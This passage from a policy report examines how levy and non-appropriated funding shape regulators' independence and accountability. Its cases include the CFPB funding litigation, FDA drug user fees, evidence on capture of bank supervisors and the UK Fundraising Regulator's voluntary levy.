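The board had already survived an attempt to abolish it. In May 2025, the House passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill that would have moved the board's duties to the SEC, which would then have needed appropriations for that work. In June, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, concluded that the proposal did not qualify for the process that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority. Keeping it would have required 60 of 100 votes, more than the narrow Republican majority had,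 so it did not reach the final law. The board's levy gave it no legal protection against abolition.

### Protections that would have worked

Each method used one of the four decisions over a levy, so a law has to protect the decision a government is likely to use. For each case, the table shows a protection that would have blocked it and a way politicians could still reduce the regulator's money.

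| Case | Protection that would have blocked it | What politicians could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's cap | Let Ofcom set its budget without a ministerial ceiling | Appoint a board that wants to spend less |
| Brazil's freezes | Exempt levy-funded spending from the Fiscal Responsibility Law's limits | Set a low ceiling in the annual budget |
| US patent fees | Let the office spend its fees without an appropriation, and exempt it from automatic cuts | Lower the fees |
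| SEBI's surplus | Return any surplus to the firms through lower fees | Pass a new law to claim it |
| The PCAOB's budget | Let the board set its own budget, and give its members secure terms | Abolish the board by statute |

The Brazilian bill would have protected ANEEL from the R$34.3 million freeze, but not from a budget ceiling R$128.7 million below its request. If the government lost the power to freeze regulators' money, it might set the next ceiling lower to compensate. A stronger law would tie ANEEL's initial budget to its income or its costs and exempt that amount from freezes.

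The PCAOB needs more than a limit on the SEC's right to reject its budgets. Congress could provide that the previous year's budget continues whenever the two bodies disagree, but that would have achieved little in 2026. They did not formally disagree that year, because the board, whose members the SEC chooses, proposed the cut itself.

Protections that need the government's agreement every year are the weakest. Lula needed only a veto to remove the clause protecting regulators in 2026. A permanent statute is harder to undo, but India changed SEBI's position through a budget law, and the US Congress lowered the consumer bureau's funding cap the same way. A constitutional guarantee would be stronger still. At the June hearing, one Brazilian senator pointed to a proposed constitutional amendment that would give the central bank control of its own budget. The bill for the 12 regulators would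 protect them only by statute, which a later Congress could repeal.

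## Did funding outside the annual budget protect the US consumer finance regulator?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees how American banks, lenders and debt collectors treat the public. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and exempted its funding from yearly votes, an exemption it refused the SEC. Since February 2025, people who want to close or drastically shrink the bureau have been running it. It still exists and receives money, but it had lost a third of its staff by March 2026 and started only one public enforcement case in the year to June 2026.

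### A letter to the central bank every quarter

Each quarter, the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" and requests it in writing from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which must transfer that amount, up to a yearly ceiling. The law bars the congressional appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). The law also exempts the money from apportionment, in which the White House budget office releases an agency's funds in instalments. Unspent money stays in the bureau's account and does not expire. The bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, but the Federal Reserve has no control over it.

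To set the ceiling, Congress took the Federal Reserve's operating expenses for 2009, which were $4.98 billion, and allowed the bureau 12% of that figure from fiscal 2013. The amount rises each year with the cost of employing state and local government workers:

ceiling = 12% × $4.98 billion × growth in employment costs since 2013

The funding ceiling was $597.6 million in 2013 and $823 million in 2025. Because it is calculated from a fixed 2009 figure, the Federal Reserve can't lower it by cutting its own costs.

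The bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve, not from an industry levy. The Federal Reserve earns most of its income from government and mortgage bonds and normally sends its profit to the Treasury. Each dollar the bureau receives therefore usually leaves the Treasury with a dollar less, just as if Congress had appropriated it. The OCC, by contrast, charges the banks it supervises.

The CFPB is still the strongest available test of whether a regulator can be insulated from political cuts. Ministers cap Ofcom's budget, the PCAOB needs the SEC to approve its budget, and the SEC needs an appropriation from Congress, but nobody outside the CFPB had a yearly say over its money. The OCC has similar freedom, but its leaders haven't tried to shut it down, as the CFPB's did. The case can't show how firms behave when they fund their regulator, because they don't fund the CFPB.

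### Two directors who asked for nothing

Mick Mulvaney, acting director during President Trump's first term, requested no money for one quarter in early 2018 and used $120 million of the bureau's reserves instead. The bureau's spending fell nearly 20% between 2017 and 2019, then rose 40% by 2023. Congress did not change the funding formula in those years, so the swings mostly reflected what successive directors wanted.

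Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget director, took over the CFPB in February 2025 after Trump dismissed its director, Rohit Chopra. On his first full day, Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. He called its balance of $711.6 million "excessive" and said he was turning off "this spigot", Banking Dive reported. The bureau's *Funds transfer requests* list contains no further letter until January 2026.

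The bureau could keep paying its staff because Chopra had already requested $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Vought could plausibly justify requesting nothing because the bureau had hundreds of millions of dollars in reserve. Those reserves also kept the bureau running through nine months without new money, which gave its defenders time to go to court. The uncommitted balance for general expenses fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million by the end of September.

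### The ceiling of July 2025

The One Big Beautiful Bill lowered the percentage in the formula from 12% to 6.5% and left the rest alone. For fiscal 2025, with employment costs up about 38% since 2013, the new calculation was:

6.5% × $4.98 billion × 1.38 = about $446 million

That was 46% below the old ceiling of $823 million. For fiscal 2026, Vought put the new ceiling at about $467 million.

Funding the bureau outside the annual budget did not prevent the cut, because Congress changed the statute itself by a simple majority. The source of the bureau's money may even have made the cut easier to defend. Legislators could present it as a saving for the Treasury, whereas a smaller industry levy mainly saves the firms money.

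The lower ceiling has not yet limited the bureau's funding. Under Vought, the bureau requested a total of $272.5 million for fiscal 2026, more than $190 million below the $467 million the law allowed. The ceiling will matter more to a director who wants to rebuild the bureau, because even the full $467 million would be 36% less than the $729 million it received in 2024, before allowing for inflation.

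Members of Congress have introduced bills to restore the old percentage, to lower the ceiling to zero and to abolish the bureau outright.

### What are "combined earnings"?

Vought also tried to cut the staff from about 1,700 to 207. The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson, of the federal trial court in Washington, issued a preliminary injunction barring mass layoffs while the case went on. The bureau therefore couldn't eliminate its payroll, but it would have no way to pay those employees if it ran out of money. In October 2025 Vought said in an interview that he wanted the bureau gone within two or three months.

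The law requires the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings". On 7 November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that this phrase means profits. The Federal Reserve had been making losses since September 2022, because it was paying banks more interest on their deposits than it earned on bonds bought when rates were low. On this reading it had no earnings to transfer, so Vought could not lawfully ask for any.

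The alternative was to ask Congress for an appropriation. In December, Vought told Congress and the President that the bureau would need $279.6 million to last until the end of September 2026, according to Dodd Frank Update (2025). The opinion would have put the bureau back in the annual budget, at least while the losses continued, without Congress amending the law.

It would also have tied the bureau's funding to interest rates. When one platform makes no profit, the European Commission can charge the others more, but the bureau has only one payer and so can't make up a shortfall this way.

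### Three rulings against the administration

Jackson rejected the opinion on 30 December 2025, days before the bureau would probably have run out of cash (Sweet, 2025, *No, the White House can't defund the CFPB, judge says*, Associated Press). She held that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve earns before deducting expenses. The transfers had continued smoothly through three years of Federal Reserve losses, and she said the administration had "manufactured" the funding lapse.

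On 9 January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million while saying he disagreed with her, according to the National Law Review's *In a Retreat, CFPB Submits $145 Million Funding Request Following Court Order* (2026). The money arrived four days later and was a little over half of what the bureau had previously needed for a quarter.

In March 2026, Judge Edward Davila in California ruled for Rise Economy and two other groups that campaign on consumer finance. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) sets out his reasoning:

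- The director has a duty to work out what the bureau needs and to ask for it.
- The director has no authority to decide what counts as the Federal Reserve's earnings.
- Congress writes "net earnings" when it means profits, and it did not do so here.
- Congress wanted steady funding, which the administration's reading would interrupt whenever the Federal Reserve lost money.

Davila permanently barred the bureau from relying on the opinion and ordered it, with no end date, to keep requesting the funding the director considers reasonably necessary.

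Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon issued the third ruling on 25 September 2026, in a suit by 22 Democratic attorneys general. She noted that the Justice Department's version of profit deducted only interest, not the Federal Reserve's other expenses, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. She also found that Vought had breached the Constitution's separation of powers, because by refusing funds that Congress had provided, he had in effect used Congress's power over public money.

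By then the Federal Reserve was profitable again and Vought had resumed his requests, so the government argued there was nothing left to decide. Aiken disagreed, because the same dispute could return if the Federal Reserve made losses again. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026) presents the ruling as an order to request funding. But according to the National Law Review, Aiken cancelled Vought's decisions and declared them unlawful but declined to issue an injunction for a fiscal year that had only days left.

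The bureau has not appealed any of the three funding rulings and, according to the National Law Review, is unlikely to. The Review calls the two later suits "piling on", since Jackson's opinion alone would stop any director from using the Justice Department's theory. That seems too confident, because her ruling enforced a preliminary injunction that the bureau is still appealing. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington told her to reconsider the injunction given a new, smaller layoff plan, and kept the appeal on hold, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*. If the injunction is lifted, Davila's permanent order will matter a great deal.

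### The argument that the judges were wrong

Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by a law firm that advises financial companies, argues that Jackson misread the law. It says that "earnings" means profits, both in the statute and under the accounting principles that apply to the Federal Reserve, and that the bureau should ask Congress for an appropriation if it runs short of money. The blog takes no position on whether the bureau should close.

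The blog also objects to Jackson's reliance on past practice. Earlier directors drew money during the losses, but repeating a payment doesn't make it lawful, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law.

The remaining objection rests on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which requires Congress to authorise federal spending by law. The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, but according to the blog, drawing on a loss-making central bank creates a new constitutional problem. The reasoning is presumably that Congress approved payments from a particular source, so the permission ends when that source is empty.

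Davila has the better argument about whether "earnings" means profits. If it did, Congress would have had no need to write "net earnings" in other laws. Aiken's observation also counts against the administration, because a figure that leaves out some expenses isn't profit in the ordinary sense either. The argument for profits is still a serious one, since companies that report their earnings usually mean profits, and Congress could have written "revenue" if it meant revenue.

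*Loper Bright* helps the critics less than they suggest, because judges can treat long practice as evidence of what the statute's words meant without deferring to anyone. The case also means that judges owe no deference to Vought or the Justice Department. The constitutional objection is harder to dismiss, but similar arguments from companies the bureau has sued have so far failed.

The administration has little evidence for its view of what Congress intended. The law's two main sponsors, Chris Dodd and Barney Frank, joined a brief in the California case, and the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Rise Economy v. Vought* summarises the brief. Sponsors' statements fifteen years later are weak evidence, but the brief also cites Dodd's explanation from the time that the funding would operate "automatically". Funding that stops whenever interest rates rise sharply is hard to reconcile with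 that description.

No appeals court has decided the question. The Federal Reserve is back in profit, so both readings now allow transfers, and the disagreement may not matter again until the Fed next makes a loss.

### Money and staff since 2024

Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service. The 2026 request is the total requested in that year's quarterly letters, and staff numbers are for the end of the fiscal year unless the table gives another date.

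| Fiscal year | Ceiling ($ million) | Requested ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 785 | 729 | 1,758 |
| 2025 | 823, then 446 | 494 | 1,421 |
| 2026 | about 467 | 272.5 | 1,174 (27 March) |

Vought asked for nothing in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. After the courts intervened, his requests still fell, from $145 million in the second quarter to $75.8 million in the third and $51.7 million in the fourth. Even the fourth-quarter request was more than he wanted. In his July letter, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) said he had chosen the figure to comply with Jackson's injunction and believed the bureau could do its legal duties on "a significantly smaller budget".

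This shows how much the bureau's remaining income depends on the injunction against layoffs. A judge can order a director to request the funding he considers necessary, but the director can comply with a very small request if he thinks the bureau needs little. Vought had to ask for more because he had over a thousand employees he couldn't lay off en masse. As employees leave by choice, the payroll shrinks, and so does the amount he has to request.

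Many employees have left. In May 2026 the bureau said it would move all its staff to Washington, which was likely to prompt more resignations (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*). The revised layoff plan would go further, leaving 556 employees. The table gives the plan's figures for selected divisions (CFPB, 2026).

| Division | Authorised posts | Staff in March 2026 | Staff to keep |
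|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 228 | 142 | 125 |
| Legal | 87 | 60 | 60 |
| Whole bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

The bureau would keep nearly nine in ten of the people who study markets and write rules, but fewer than a quarter of those who supervise firms. That could suit leaders who want to inspect firms less and repeal existing rules, since repeal takes lawyers and economists. The bureau argues that the remaining staff could still carry out its core legal duties.

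In July 2026 the bureau and the union agreed to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026). Vought's term ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, became acting director. Trump's nominee for the permanent job, Bruce Johnson, told senators he had an "open mind" about staffing, according to Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*.

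### Enforcement stopped before the money did

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the bureau started one public enforcement action and resolved nine, including the one it started. It ended 16 orders against firms early and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. The bureau cited no firm for lending discrimination. Five public cases were still in court at the end of June.

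Judging by the available figures, consumers have also been getting less money back. The bureau returned more than $21 billion to consumers over about 14 years, an average of about $1.5 billion a year, though a few very large cases probably account for much of that. The bureau cites as an example of its new approach a settlement worth just over $250,000 for about 2,000 customers of Bilt, a rewards company, after problems when the company changed partner banks.

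The bureau's leaders say they now prefer voluntary repayment to litigation and concentrate on cases with identifiable victims. Voluntary repayment may well get consumers their money sooner. The bureau also says most of the firms whose orders it ended had already paid what they owed. But one new case in a year is very little for a regulator that still had 137 enforcement staff in March.

A shortage of money can't explain why enforcement collapsed. In fiscal 2025, the bureau committed about as much for its general operations as it had in 2022, after adjusting for rising costs. The protected money kept paying employees. For much of that year, though, the bureau's leaders barred them from doing most of their work, and what work continued was largely undoing earlier decisions, as Sweet reported. Bank examinations had also stopped, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After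 Court Order*.

The bureau's inspector general has since found that lower staffing had "hindered the agency's ability to perform key activities", according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. For example, one person was managing the inventory of the bureau's data, which includes consumer complaints and confidential records on banks. The inspector general rated the bureau's information security at 2 out of 5. The bureau replied that it had cut the number of security vulnerabilities by 55% and had suffered no major breach in fiscal 2026.

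### What the funding structure changed

The bureau's funding never depended on a yearly vote in Congress, so appropriators who disliked the bureau could not freeze its budget the way House Republicans tried to freeze the SEC's. Bills to bring the bureau into the annual appropriations process have not become law.

Because the CFPB is funded outside the annual budget, House appropriators also have no routine way to give it more money than its leaders request. They proposed doing so for the SEC when its leaders asked for a deep cut for fiscal 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), but they can't raise the bureau's income through the normal budget unless they first create an appropriation for it.

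Congress gave up its power over the bureau's funding to a single director. This worked well for the bureau when the director wanted a strong regulator, but replacing that one person was enough to stop the money. Congress could have required the Federal Reserve to transfer the previous quarter's amount if no request arrived. That would have prevented the quarters of zero funding, but it would not have made Vought open investigations.

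Congress needed only one vote to lower the ceiling permanently. A future director can reverse Vought's small funding requests with one letter but can't reverse a lower ceiling. Vought seems to have understood this advantage of changing the law. In July 2026, shortly before he left, he urged a House committee to restrict the bureau's funding and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

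The main benefit of the funding structure was that it gave outsiders a legal duty to enforce. Courts cannot order Congress to vote an agency more money, but this law said that the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" what the bureau needs, and judges could hold the director to that. Employees, consumer groups and states all sued, and each could point to a loss of their own. The states, for example, rely on the bureau's complaint system, which handled about 8,800 complaints from Oregon in 2024.

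However, court protection is slow and guarantees little. The first funding ruling came after nine months without new money, and none of the three judges set an amount. The rulings kept the bureau open but could not make it regulate actively.

Ballard Spahr suggests the bureau could regain its former standing from 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. A new director could then request the legal maximum within days, without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. Unless Congress has raised the ceiling by then, that maximum will still be based on 6.5%.

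## Does paying for the regulator give industry influence over it?

The main objection to an industry levy is that a regulator may go easy on the firms that pay its staff. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Banks do not pay for the CFPB, so the better evidence comes from supervisors that do charge banks, and from the US drug regulator, which gets most of its money for reviewing new medicines from drug companies. These cases make it fairly clear that paying firms can shape a regulator's priorities, but much less clear that they can buy lenient decisions.

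### How a fee could become influence

A firm has the most obvious leverage when it can choose its regulator. Suppose the Ferry Safety Office had a rival in a neighbouring port, and Northern, which pays 50 million of the Office's 100 million income, could register its ships there instead. A harsh inspection could cost the Office half its income. Northern would not need to offer a bribe or make a threat, because the head of the Office would already know how losing Northern would affect the payroll.

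Renegotiating a levy can give firms influence even if they can't move to another regulator. If the levy expires every five years and the Office has to agree a new one with the ferry companies, the companies can ask for something in return. They will probably ask for quick inspections and more meetings with officials, which may be sensible requests. But passengers, who care more about safety, don't pay the levy and may not be included in the talks.

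Performance targets can also distort inspectors' decisions. Companies that pay for inspections can reasonably expect them on time, and delays are much easier to count than accidents that a slower inspection would have prevented. An inspector who has doubts about a ship the day before the deadline therefore has a reason to let it sail.

Finally, a regulator may depend on a few large payers, as an AI regulator probably would. Cost recovery protects the Office's income if Northern's share shrinks, but ministers may still listen if Northern threatens to move abroad. The EU's levy on large platforms is mildly reassuring, because even the companies suing over their fees paid on time in 2025.

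### Do bank supervisors favour the banks that pay them?

Kisin and Manela (2014) studied this question for banking in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. It is hard to separate the effect of the fee from the effects of the bank's other characteristics, because large banks pay more but are also more complicated and better connected. A bank that pays twice as much as another and gets a better rating may simply be safer. A convincing test needs the fee or the supervisor to change for a reason unrelated to the bank's health.

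In the US, state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a timetable set by law, so a bank can't time its exams to get the more lenient one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how each applied identical rules. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did.

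After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower returns on their assets, according to Agarwal's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary of an early version of the research. States that were lenient by the federal standard had more bank failures. The early version cited regulatory capture as one cause of the leniency, because state banking departments rely on fees from the banks they supervise.

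The published version moved away from that explanation, attributing the difference mainly to the weight state supervisors gave local economic conditions and partly to their more limited resources. It found no support for self-interest as the cause. A state supervisor may hesitate to downgrade a struggling town's only bank regardless of who pays for the examination. Although the rotation is good evidence that supervisors differ in strictness, it is therefore weak evidence that fees cause the difference.

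The end of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is another test. The OTS supervised savings banks until 2011, when Congress abolished it, partly because of a view that its lax supervision had contributed to large failures such as Washington Mutual's. Its powers went to the OCC and the FDIC. *The death of a regulator* found that the new supervisors were stricter with the former OTS banks, and that these banks then increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%.

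After Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), its banks moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised them more strictly. Banks fund these two agencies, as they did the OTS, so fees alone don't make a supervisor lenient. The change gives some support to the case for a single regulator, because supervision got tougher when banks had one less agency to choose from. But the OTS may have been weak because of competition between supervisors, its leaders or its culture, and Congress changed all of these at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

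### The fees that drug companies pay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Its slow reviews were the main reason for the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The act let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money for more reviewers. Congress later created similar programmes for medical devices, generic drugs and biosimilars, which are close copies of medicines made from living cells.

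The FDA has become much more dependent on these fees. The figures below, from the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), show how much of each programme's cost the fees covered.

| Programme | First fiscal year of fees | Share in that year | Share in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name drugs | 1993 | 7% | 75% |
| Medical devices | 2003 | 11% | 44% |
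| Generic drugs | 2013 | 45% | 77% |
| Biosimilars | 2013 | 0% | 73% |

Fees of all kinds made up over 46% of the FDA's total budget in fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2025, the brand-name programme spent $1.360 billion from fees and $399 million from public money, so fees covered about 77% of its spending.

Congress set conditions to stop drug fees from replacing public money. The FDA can collect the fees only if its general appropriation for salaries and expenses is at least as high as in 1997, after adjusting for inflation. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, that minimum was $1.59 billion for fiscal 2025, and Congress provided $3.52 billion. Congress could have cut the appropriation by more than half without stopping the fees.

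A separate condition sets a minimum for the public money that the FDA spends on drug reviews. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, 28% less than the FDA actually spent. These rules protect against a collapse in public funding, but they did not stop companies from becoming the main source of money for drug reviews.

The FDA also needs Congress's permission every year to collect drug fees. The annual spending law has to specify how much the agency may collect, so it still depends on appropriations despite its industry funding.

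### Who negotiates the terms?

The FDA's authority to charge these fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate performance goals, such as review deadlines, and record them in a commitment letter. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. Congress also treats the renewal as "must pass" legislation, because letting the fees lapse would leave a large gap in the FDA's budget. This gives the companies a strong negotiating position, although slower reviews would hurt them too.

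In the latest talks, the FDA negotiated the agreement with industry and consulted consumer advocates about it in separate meetings. In one negotiating session, industry representatives proposed changes to the draft wording on protocols for important clinical trials, and the FDA promised to respond at a later meeting, according to FDA minutes. In April 2026, the FDA gave consumer advocates an overview of the proposed agreement, and they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA's (2026) summary. A half-hour meeting in May confirmed that the negotiations with industry were over, according to another FDA (2026) summary.

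The advocates had some say, since the May meeting was the seventh in its series and the public could comment on the draft until October. But commenting on an agreement gives a group less influence than helping to write it. Here industry influences the regulator's priorities through an open, official procedure.

Steven Grossman, a policy consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, says the fee pays for timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes" on individual approvals.

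The way the fees work supports him. A company owes the application fee when it submits a drug, whether or not the FDA approves it. This fee is meant to supply only 20% of the fee revenue, and the other 80% comes from an annual charge on each approved product. A formula sets the total the FDA aims to collect each year, so approving more products should mainly lower the charge on each one rather than raise the FDA's revenue. The FDA also pools the money, so a company's fee doesn't go to the team reviewing its drug.

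### Faster reviews and safety

The business case for the fees is that they speed up drug reviews. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines were first approved abroad, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one, and about 70% of new medicines are first approved in the United States.

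The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls this "a direct result" of the fee programme. The Chamber represents businesses that benefit from quick approvals, and it compares an average with a median, which makes the improvement look somewhat clearer than it is. Computers and scientific methods also changed over those three decades. Still, the fees paid for more reviewers to work on a backlog, so they probably made some difference.

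*The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Vogt and Randall, 2002), a briefing for Congress, reports that critics argued faster reviews compromised safety and pointed to drugs recalled soon after approval. A few recalls can't show that the fees caused the harm. When most new drugs reached other countries first, doctors abroad could discover some dangerous side effects before the FDA decided whether to approve the drugs. If American patients now get most drugs first, more of those discoveries will happen in the United States, even if the FDA reviews every application as carefully as before.

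Patients who get a useful drug a year earlier benefit, but they are harder to identify than patients harmed by a bad one. A fair assessment would compare the two groups and separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of having more reviewers. A regulator could set deadlines without charging fees, or hire the same reviewers with public money and set no deadlines. If the deadlines cause the harm, changing them would be a more direct fix than abolishing the fees.

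The original law let the FDA spend the fees only on work done between receiving an application and deciding on it. The fees therefore paid for faster approvals but not for finding problems afterwards. Amendments in 1997, 2002 and 2007 extended the fees to other work, including collecting reports of side effects after approval. The range of permitted spending is an important safeguard, because a regulator can more easily do the work that its main source of income covers.

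### The staff cuts of 2025 and the next agreement

Drug fees did not stop the Trump administration from cutting the FDA's staff in 2025. The fee programme's accounts show that the cuts were not caused by a lack of money.

| Drug fee programme ($ million) | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees collected, after refunds | 1,381 | 1,458 |
| Fees spent | 1,377 | 1,360 |
| Of which payroll | 918 | 972 |
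| Of which operating costs | 254 | 168 |
| Carried into the next year | 297 | 414 |

Companies paid 6% more, but the FDA spent slightly less of their money and carried forward an extra $117 million. Its main drug centre hired only one of the four reviewers it had planned to add for a growing workload. Operating spending fell by a third, but payroll spending rose, so the accounts do not show a collapse in fee-funded staffing that year. However, the accounts include almost four months before the administration took office, and they can't show whether reviewers worked more slowly after losing colleagues who supported them.

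The next agreement more strongly suggests that the cuts did damage. It would reserve enough money to restaff the drug programme to its fiscal 2025 level, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The FDA would hardly need to do that if it still had those people. As at the CFPB, the money survived, but the people in charge decided how many staff to employ.

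Drug companies have good reason to object when their regulator loses reviewers, because their own products then wait longer. Their objections give the regulator a form of protection that one funded by general taxation may lack. But this protection may not cover all of the regulator's work. A company that wants a quick review has less reason to lobby for more inspectors at its factories.

The proposed agreement would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032 and follows more than a year of negotiations. It would lower the programme's base revenue by a net $48.3 million, about 3% of the 2025 target. According to the Akin Gump summary, the reduction comes mostly from administrative savings, partly offset by a small increase for new posts. The agreement would also lower the maximum reserve the FDA can keep, which in 2025 was 14 weeks of spending. That would save companies from paying for an idle balance but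 leave the FDA with less money for an emergency. From fiscal 2030, an outside review of the programme's efficiency could lead to lower revenue.

Some of the terms suit the government more than the industry as a whole. A company would pay half the usual application fee if its application included an early-stage trial begun in the United States after 1 October 2027, and only US-based companies could get the small business waiver. So besides the risk of capture by industry, there is a risk that a government will use a renegotiation to pursue its trade policy.

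The FDA must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027, and its current authority to charge fees expires on 30 September 2027. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has urged Congress to renew that authority well before it expires.

### When firms can refuse to pay

The UK's Fundraising Regulator handles complaints about how charities raise money. A cross-party review recommended that large fundraising charities help fund it, so the regulator asked every charity that had spent £100,000 or more on fundraising in 2014–15 to pay a voluntary levy. By summer 2017, the regulator was short of money.

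The regulator invoiced 2,011 charities, then found that 219 should not have been included. Another 372 had not paid. Of these, 246 had not replied, 69 were still negotiating and 57 had refused, according to Civil Society News. The regulator put the potential loss from refusals at £312,000. It cut its draft budget for the second year to £1.8 million, £160,000 below what it had described as the minimum it needed.

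UK Fundraising's *Fundraising Regulator denies it is "running on reserves"* reported that some charities did not pay the levy because they did not want to spend donations on a regulator, some because they disliked getting an invoice for a supposedly voluntary payment, and others because they thought it included charities too small to afford it. Neither outlet reported that charities withheld money to punish the regulator for a decision against them. Most of the charities that did not pay were smaller ones, and many had not answered.

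All but a handful of the largest charities paid, and the regulator denied that it was relying on its reserves. It expected to raise the full £1.8 million. The shortfall was therefore more a problem of collecting the levy than of industry influence over the regulator. It still shows how vulnerable a regulator is when its funding is voluntary, because any charity that disliked a ruling could legally stop paying. The regulator's chief executive reminded charities that ministers had the power to make the levy compulsory, and said the regulator was considering a compulsory levy for its third year.

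### Lobbying and jobs

Firms can influence a regulator through lobbying, which is separate from the fees that fund it. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* found that supervisors were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against US banks that lobbied than against banks that did not. The lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse, so good behaviour is unlikely to explain the milder treatment. Industry funds many US bank supervisors, so the study can't show whether lobbying works as well on tax-funded regulators.

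Industry can also influence regulators through the prospect of a job. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) describes a study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues of US federal employees, who face restrictions on their work after leaving government if they earn above a certain salary. An unusually large number earned just under that limit. In agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, the researchers estimated that 49% of regulators responded to the prospect of a private-sector job, giving up 7.4% of their potential pay to stay free to take one. The regulators who later moved to industry started fewer enforcement actions and wrote rules that cost firms less.

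This finding complicates the case for ring-fencing because the estimate is for agencies with limited political supervision. Protecting a regulator from politicians might leave it more open to influence from the firms that could hire its staff. The study did not test that directly, but the risk is a good reason to combine independent funding with strict rules on what officials can do after they leave.

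Replacing a levy with taxes would mostly change where firms apply pressure. Firms that pay nothing to a tax-funded regulator, such as the CFTC, can still try to weaken it by asking sympathetic legislators to cut its appropriation.

### Which safeguards does the evidence support?

Compulsory payment is the safeguard with the clearest support. It would have let the Fundraising Regulator pursue the charities that refused to pay or ignored its invoices, and it stops a firm from legally withdrawing its money after an unwelcome decision. But it can't prevent every kind of influence, since drug companies must pay FDA fees and still negotiate the agency's goals.

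Giving firms only one possible regulator is also a sensible protection, because the regulator need not fear losing fee-payers to a rival, but the evidence is less direct. Supervision became stricter after Congress abolished the OTS, yet banks could still choose between state and national charters, so this was not a clean test of having only one regulator. A regulator with no domestic rival may still worry about firms leaving the country.

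Fixing the rate or the cost formula in permanent law would remove the regular renegotiation that gives drug companies so much influence. None of the evidence above tests this directly. A study could do so at the FDA, which also has fees that don't expire, by checking whether industry has less say over the work those fees fund. The rate would need to rise with inflation and workload, or the regulator would soon have to return to the legislature for more money. A permanent formula also makes mistakes harder to correct, so the public should be able to request a review without the paying firms having a veto.

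Keeping fines out of the regulator's budget, as Ofcom does, removes a motive to punish firms too often, but it does little to stop a regulator from being too lenient with the firms that pay its levy.

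## Is a budget outside annual legislative control lawful and accountable?

A levy that protects a regulator from hostile politicians also protects it from those with good reason to intervene. Voters can't dismiss the head of a regulator, and if their representatives no longer vote on its budget each year, voters lose one of their few regular ways to correct it. Courts in the United States and the European Union have mostly let legislatures decide whether to fund regulators this way, so such a budget is usually lawful. Whether it is accountable depends on what replaces the yearly vote.

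### What elected members lose

An annual appropriation and a permanent levy differ most when the legislature does nothing. Suppose the lower house of a parliament thinks the Ferry Safety Office has become reckless, and the upper house disagrees. If the Office needs a new appropriation each year, the lower house can refuse to pass one, and the upper house has to bargain or let the Office close. If the Office has a permanent levy, it keeps receiving money until both houses agree to change the law. The lower house can still hold hearings, but it has little leverage over the Office.

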